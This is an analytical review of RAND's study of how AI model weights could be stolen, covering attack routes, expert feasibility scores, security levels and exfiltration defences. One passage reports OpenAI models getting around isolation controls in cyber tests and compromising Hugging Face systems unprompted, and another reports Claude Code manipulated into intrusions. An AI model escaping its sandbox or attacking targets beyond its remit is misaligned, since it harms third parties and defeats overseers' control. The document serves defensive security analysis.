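Burglary is riskier than hacking from abroad, but a capable attacker can anonymously hire local criminals to take the risk. The attacker may not need to enter the office, since employees take laptops home and leave them in hotel rooms. Almost 12 per cent of more than 20,000 reported US data breaches involved a physical element, though RAND warns that its source may define this differently.

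Attackers are much less likely to use force. Robbers in Chicago took server equipment from a commercial data centre that thieves had already hit three times in two years. The robbery shows that such sites can be poorly guarded, but a thief who steals encrypted disks still needs the keys to read them.

On the day of Myanmar's 2021 coup, the military sent soldiers to break into data centres nationwide, and they held at gunpoint any employees who resisted. This is clear evidence that an army can seize data centres in its own country. A foreign army would also have to get past the defending state's forces and risk retaliation. RAND offers only an analogy for that situation, the attack on a nuclear power plant in Ukraine. Myanmar is therefore more relevant to an AI company worried about its own government.

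### Attacking through suppliers

SolarWinds makes software that organisations use to manage their networks. In an attack that began in 2019, a group linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service took control of the company's build system, which assembles programmers' files into a finished product. The build system swapped in malicious files, but the programmers saw only their own code. About 18,000 organisations downloaded the resulting updates.

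The attackers then chose more than 200 of these organisations for further intrusion, including Microsoft, Cisco and several US government departments. They controlled each of these attacks by hand and copied emails, documents and security certificates. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the attackers had about 14 months of undetected access. An AI company that installed the update would have been exposed even if its own code was flawless, and many AI companies rely on Microsoft and Cisco products.

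In 2013, attackers stole personal or financial information on as many as 110 million customers of the retailer Target. RAND writes that they got in through Target's heating and ventilation system, and lists the case under equipment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues more accurately describe a breach through the heating and ventilation vendor, since the attackers used a login stolen from that contractor. The case therefore belongs under vendors with access, and its practical lesson is to limit what a contractor's account can reach.

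RAND also cites allegations that China tampered with computer hardware to access the servers of leading US companies. The best-known version is a 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek story about tiny spy chips on server boards made by Supermicro. Apple and Amazon, which the story named as victims, denied the claims, and nobody has publicly produced one of the altered boards.

Tampering with hardware before delivery is more plausible as a general method than the story that China did it to US servers, which the public record doesn't establish. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite press reports that the US National Security Agency intercepted network equipment on its way to Syria's state telecommunications company, implanted malware and sent it on. A state that can do this to a telecommunications company could presumably do it to an AI company.

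### Stuxnet combined several routes

Stuxnet was malware that destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear site. It used at least four zero-days and could spread through USB sticks, shared network folders and a flaw in printing software. These details are well established because researchers have studied the code.

How Stuxnet reached the isolated site is less certain. RAND cites a 2019 Yahoo News investigation reporting that the attackers set up front companies to get a mechanic into Natanz. The mechanic allegedly plugged a USB device into the control systems or into an engineer's computer. The attackers also compromised five of the site's suppliers. If the account is right, the operation needed software flaws, suppliers and a person on site, and blocking only one of these might not have stopped it.

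Stuxnet was sabotage, however. The attackers had to get a small program in, whereas someone stealing weights also has to get terabytes out.

### Recruiting, threatening or planting people

RAND explains that foreign spies can recruit a company's employees without openly asking them to betray it. Recruiters can hide who they are and invent a cause that suits the target. They might tell an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast that a leak would slow it down, or pose as a journalist to one who wants more transparency. They can also disguise a bribe, for example as payment for trying out a new product.

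Ana Montes willingly gave US secrets to Cuba from 1985 to 2001. Cuban intelligence had approached her because she openly opposed US policy in Central America. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, claimed he did it purely for money. In 2023, US authorities arrested two Navy sailors accused of passing military information to China for bribes, and one later pleaded guilty.

A recruiter can begin to extort an employee by persuading them to do a small favour, such as copying a harmless file, and then threatening to report it unless they do more. Besides the allegation about Ukrainian officers, RAND cites reports that China threatens and coerces exiles around the world.

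The evidence for planted job candidates is weaker. Philby is a good example, since Soviet intelligence recruited him at university and directed him towards sensitive government work, but that was in the 1930s. RAND says he worked for MI5, but he actually worked for MI6. RAND's example from the technology industry is Hanjuan Jin, a Motorola engineer accused of sending confidential material to China. A US court convicted her of stealing trade secrets but acquitted her of economic espionage for China, and RAND gives no evidence that anyone had placed her at the company.

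The last two routes target the organisation itself. An investor might build financial influence over an AI company, then push it into a partnership that gives the investor's associates legitimate access. Or some of the company's executives might knowingly sell access, often in secret. RAND's evidence for these routes is weak. It cites the US government's 2020 charges against Huawei for the first and a court-approved wiretap system for the second.

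Even a small risk per person adds up when many people have access. Nevo asks listeners to imagine 50 employees who can read the weights, each with a 98 per cent chance of never leaking them. If their choices are independent, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent. With ten employees, it is about 82 per cent. The 98 per cent is only an assumption, but the calculation is a good argument for giving fewer people full access or requiring several people to act together.

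### Why the 2026 study rates human routes higher

RAND's 2024 study gave all five human routes the lowest score for OC1 and OC2 attackers, meaning at most a 20 per cent chance of success. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' 2026 study of algorithmic know-how uses the same five tiers, and its participants rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for every tier.

Much of the gap comes from whether the attacker wants an idea or the weights. Workshop participants said that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, which underlies modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Even an amateur can sometimes learn an idea from a careless employee. Weights can't leak in conversation because nobody can recite a trillion of them.

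The 2026 study lists 44 attack vectors, six of them new. Two of the new ones are human intelligence routes, in which an attacker draws information out of employees in conversation or learns it from former employees. Another new vector is shoulder surfing, or reading somebody's screen in person. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies, testers tried to obtain sensitive information by looking around, and succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts. None of these routes would give an attacker a weight file, but a password seen on a screen could help them reach one.

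The report describes the other 38 vectors as carried over from the 2024 study, but only 30 have a clear match in the earlier list. Seduction, for example, is now a separate human route, while organisationally approved access is no longer listed. The two reports' ratings of human intelligence therefore cover different sets of attacks.

The low 2024 scores for bribery and extortion must reflect doubts about whether a weak outside attacker could recruit the right person. (An employee who acts alone belongs to OC3.) The size of the weights can't explain the low scores, because an attack counted as successful if it directly helped somebody get closer to the weights, even if it didn't deliver the file. A bribed employee who handed over a useful password would have qualified. The type of asset still matters somewhat, because more employees know valuable ideas than have access that leads to the weights.

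Yet RAND's description of these routes makes them sound easier than the scores do. The report points out that even minor criminals can find out where somebody lives and threaten to stab them. It also gives the example of getting a local criminal to offer an employee $1,000, which is the whole OC1 budget. The scores imply that such attempts fail more than 80 per cent of the time, which may be true, but RAND gives no evidence for that failure rate.

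The studies also used different rating methods. In 2024, experts rated feasibility on a five-point scale tied to the probability of success. In 2026, participants rated each vector yes or no, and the authors converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. If the conversion was based on the share of yes answers, a vector that 18 of 20 participants considered feasible would score near the top, even if all 18 gave it only a one-in-ten chance of success.

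The scores are hard to compare in detail because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues direct readers to Appendix D for the full set, but their table of contents lists that appendix as a guide to compartmentalisation. The difference in assets explains why conversations and former employees rank so high in 2026, but it explains much less about bribery and extortion, where the 2024 scores for amateurs may be too low.

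## Which attackers can carry out which attacks, and how far can the scores be trusted?

Nevo and colleagues gave each of the 38 attack vectors five feasibility scores, one for each attacker tier. A score of 1 means that an operation has up to a 20 per cent chance of success, 2 means 20 to 40 per cent, 3 means 40 to 60 per cent, 4 means 60 to 80 per cent, and 5 means more than 80 per cent. These five vectors show how much the scores vary:

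| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

An amateur has roughly an even chance of tricking an employee in some useful way, while even a top-priority state operation has at most a 40 per cent chance of succeeding through a military takeover.

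### What the percentages measure

The scores are for attacks on an average technology company at SL1, the lowest security level. Such a company uses multifactor authentication, installs updates moderately often and relies on a cloud provider's data centres. If a vector involves defeating a particular defence, such as secure hardware, its scores are for a company that has that defence.

An attack counts as a success if it merely gets the attacker closer to the weights, so a score of 5 doesn't mean an 80 per cent chance of theft. Running code on an employee's laptop, for example, counts only if the laptop has access that helps the attacker get closer.

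The scores also reflect whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk. For example, armed break-in scores only 2 for OC4, presumably because of the consequences of getting caught. A state agency with 100 people could surely overpower a guard.

The report explains that scores describe the best member of each tier, but a note under the table refers to an arbitrary member. The explanation is probably the better guide to what the scores mean, because the experts received it.

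### How many attacks are open to each tier?

| Tier | Vectors scoring above 1 | Vectors scoring 5 |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 10 | 0 |
| OC2 | 15 | 0 |
| OC3 | 29 | 2 |
| OC4 | 37 | 9 |
| OC5 | 38 | 20 |

The biggest increase is from OC2 to OC3, which adds 14 vectors, probably partly because OC3 includes insiders, who can already enter the building and log in. Moving from OC4 to OC5, where the company becomes a state's top priority, adds only military takeover, but it more than doubles the number of vectors with at least an 80 per cent chance of success.

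Nine vectors score 1 for every tier up to OC3 and higher for at least one state tier. They are deliberate backdoors, model extraction, side channels, evading physical access controls, penetrating hardware security, armed break-in, military takeover, candidate placement and organisational leverage. Nevo and colleagues count eight, perhaps because they left out military takeover, which is feasible only at OC5. In their summary they write "about a dozen", which doesn't match the table.

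### Repeated attempts and chains of attacks

The report calls a vector with a score of 1 "likely infeasible", but that score allows for up to a 20 per cent chance of success. Suppose an attack has a 10 per cent chance of success and attackers make ten independent attempts. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9 to the power of 10, or about 35 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is about 65 per cent.

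Needing several steps lowers an attacker's chance of success. If a theft requires three independent steps and each has a 70 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. But attackers often have alternatives. If each step can be completed in two independent ways, each with a 70 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing a step rises to 91 per cent and the chance of completing all three to about 75 per cent.

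In practice, attempts are rarely independent. Ten attempts to exploit the same flaw will all fail if the company doesn't have that flaw, so the real chance could be well below 65 per cent. A company that is careless about one defence is probably careless about others, which would raise the real chance above 34 per cent. Multiplying RAND's own scores would also count some steps twice, because each score already reflects whether the attacker can carry out any earlier attacks the method depends on.

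### How the scores assign defences to security levels

Nevo and colleagues used the scores to help decide which defences belong at which security level. For each vector, they found the weakest attacker tier that scored above 1 and placed defences against that vector at the security level with the same number. Side channels first score above 1 at OC4, so defences against them start at SL4. Bribery first does so at OC3, and the report first recommends an insider threat programme at SL3. Nevo and colleagues then adjusted the levels through repeated consultation with experts, partly so that companies would have several layers of defence.

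This rule makes some scores matter much more than others. Raising an OC4 score from 4 to 5 doesn't change the security level at which a defence starts, but raising an OC1 score from 1 to 2 moves it to SL1. The rule could also leave an SL3 company with no specific protection against a method that would work for a crime syndicate one time in six, because it would score 1.

### How the experts reached the scores, and where they disagreed

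RAND's report describes the scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion, not true averages, since some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. The experts first made their own estimates, then commented on tentative scores over several rounds and discussed them in workshops.

Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and the authors encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. An expert who didn't comment on a score may have agreed with it or may not have known. Showing people a tentative number also tends to pull their answers towards it.

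The authors disregarded opinions that existing evidence directly contradicted, such as a claim that a tier couldn't carry out an attack when several of its members already had. This was sensible, but it probably pushed scores up, because documented attacks can only disprove claims that an attack is infeasible.

Experts disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5 than about the three weaker tiers. They were also especially divided over side channels and access to zero-days at scale. Most agreed that the feasibility of AI-specific attacks was very uncertain. The authors marked all five AI-specific attacks, social engineering and password cracking as vectors that could change very rapidly.

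The table doesn't give ranges, so readers can't tell whether the 2 for side channels at OC4 reflects general agreement or a split between some experts who said 1 and others who said 4. This is a serious weakness because the experts disagreed most about the state columns, which matter most to a frontier AI company.

### Are the scores too low or too high?

Nevo and colleagues warn that their assessments may underestimate the threat. States probably have methods that the experts don't know about, the public record of state operations is incomplete, and new tools make existing attacks easier. Scoring each vector separately also leaves out attackers' skill at combining them.

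The scores assume SL1 security, so a laboratory with better security should be harder to attack than they indicate. The report doesn't estimate how much harder. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing methods and attackers than for predicting whether someone will steal a particular company's model weights.

The scores are also judgements made no later than spring 2024. The later ratings by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concern know-how, so they don't update these scores.

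### Has anyone stolen a frontier model's weights?

As of December 2025, no public case had been confirmed of an outside attacker breaking into a frontier AI company and stealing its weights, and none seems to have become public in 2026 either. The Meta and Mistral leaks of 2023 and 2024 came from people outside the companies who had legitimate access. Meta had shared its model with approved researchers, and Mistral blamed an employee of an early customer.

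But attackers have broken into AI companies. According to the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (September 2026) reported that three researchers at Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) describes the effort as part of a bug-hunting programme. Neither intrusion is known to have reached any weights.

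The lack of known thefts is only weak evidence that the scores are too high, because a state that stole weights would keep quiet and the victim might never notice. It does suggest that criminals haven't been stealing frontier weights regularly, since they would probably have sold or published some of them.

### Does AI make weaker attackers more capable?

RAND's tiers depend partly on attackers' headcount, skill and time. AI can now substitute for some of each, which could let a small group operate at a higher tier than its size suggests. The Hacktron case fits this, since three people used Claude to get into a leading AI company. But they were professionals, so the case doesn't show what an amateur could do.

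States also benefit from AI. The Financial Times' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI model tests limits of global cyber defences* describes a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025. Investigators believe a Chinese state-sponsored group coordinated it. The group manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into trying to infiltrate about 30 organisations, including large technology firms and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. This is good evidence that AI can help a capable group attack many targets, but weaker evidence about how likely the group is to succeed against any one of them.

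An accident at OpenAI gives more direct evidence of what AI agents can do. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. The models had reduced safeguards and started inside OpenAI's own test environment, so an outside attacker would have had a harder task.

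The scores for breaking encryption may also need revision. RAND gave flaws in encryption and authentication a 1 for OC1 and OC2, a 2 for OC3 and a 3 for the two state tiers, OC4 and OC5. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that the NSA warned on 2 December 2026 that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) adds that US authorities don't consider the threat immediate or widespread. The discoveries don't help ordinary criminals while they remain secret. But RAND's definition of OC5 includes expertise years ahead of public knowledge, and private companies now seem to have some of that expertise.

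AI also helps defenders find and fix flaws, and OpenAI argues that defenders have a temporary advantage. But finding flaws is only useful if somebody fixes them, and the Financial Times reported concerns that companies using Anthropic's Mythos model would find more vulnerabilities than they could deal with in the near future.

RAND's scores for weaker attackers are probably now too low for vectors that depend on technical skill. The clearest candidate is finding and exploiting individual zero-days, which RAND scored 1 for OC1 and 2 for OC2. If the OC1 score rose to 2, the relevant defences would move from SL2 to SL1 under RAND's rule.

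### How quickly could the weights leave?

Most of the 38 vectors are ways of getting in. The scores largely don't account for the separate problem of getting terabytes of data out.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who controls a server and hides pieces of the weights in its answers to customers' queries. In its example, the model is one terabyte and the system sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, so an attacker who could use all of that traffic would need about a day to steal the weights.

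Their proposed defence uses a separate, trusted server to check whether the model would have produced each answer. A language model chooses its words partly at random, but the server can repeat the choices if it knows the random seed, the number that determines their sequence. Small differences in hardware and software still cause some mismatches in legitimate answers, and an attacker could hide data among them. In a test on a 30-billion-parameter model, the method limited the data an attacker could hide to less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic. This would extend the one-day theft to more than 200 days, by which time the stolen model might be out of date.

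A slower theft also gives defenders more time to notice it. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) models this by assuming a fixed chance *p* of detection each day, so the chance of finishing a theft that takes *T* days is (1 − *p*) to the power of *T*. If *p* is 2 per cent, a one-day theft has a 98 per cent chance of success and a 200-day theft has only about a 2 per cent chance.

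However, the paper shows that attackers can shorten the theft by compressing the weights first. If compression reduced 200 days to 20, the chance of success in this example would rise to about 67 per cent. An estimate based on a weight file's size on disk therefore overstates how well that size protects the weights.

A company can also limit how much data leaves its data centre in total. If the limit is 10 gigabytes, nobody can steal more than that over the network, whichever vector they used to get in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that strict limits can harm legitimate users, but that text is usually easier to compress than weights. A company could therefore compress its models' answers and set a tighter limit.

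These defences look promising against theft over a network, but Rinberg and colleagues tested theirs only on models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models. Neither would stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building.

### How secure are the leading companies on this scale?

Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's attacker tiers. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that outside reviewers had rated OpenAI and Anthropic against RAND's security levels.

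Summaries of that newspaper report differ slightly. Faisal and EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) both put the companies at or just below level 3, as does ynet's Hebrew account. Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) puts them "below" level 3 in the opening summary but "at or below" it in the article. "At or just below" is the better-supported version.

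The rating came from two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is reasonable because several SL3 measures are hard to see from outside, such as requiring more than one person to approve access to the weights and monitoring how staff use them.

But Anthropic's own statements support a similar rating. According to Faisal, the company's August 2026 risk report treats sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who use new chains of zero-days, as outside the scope of its current safeguards. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so Anthropic probably doesn't fully meet it if it can't stop sophisticated ones. Anthropic added that no frontier developer has good enough security for models at least as capable as its Claude Opus 4. *Closing the AI Security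 Gap* also puts frontier AI companies at roughly level 3.

A level 3 rating is an informal judgement, since Nevo and colleagues write that their levels are not meant to be a standard. It also doesn't measure how likely a Chinese state operation would be to succeed against either company. RAND's OC4 scores don't provide that estimate either, because they assume a target with much weaker security.

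Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that neither fully meets level 3. According to Mehta, Rosen thinks better protection would require isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and giving fewer employees access to sensitive information. These measures could slow the companies' work on new models.
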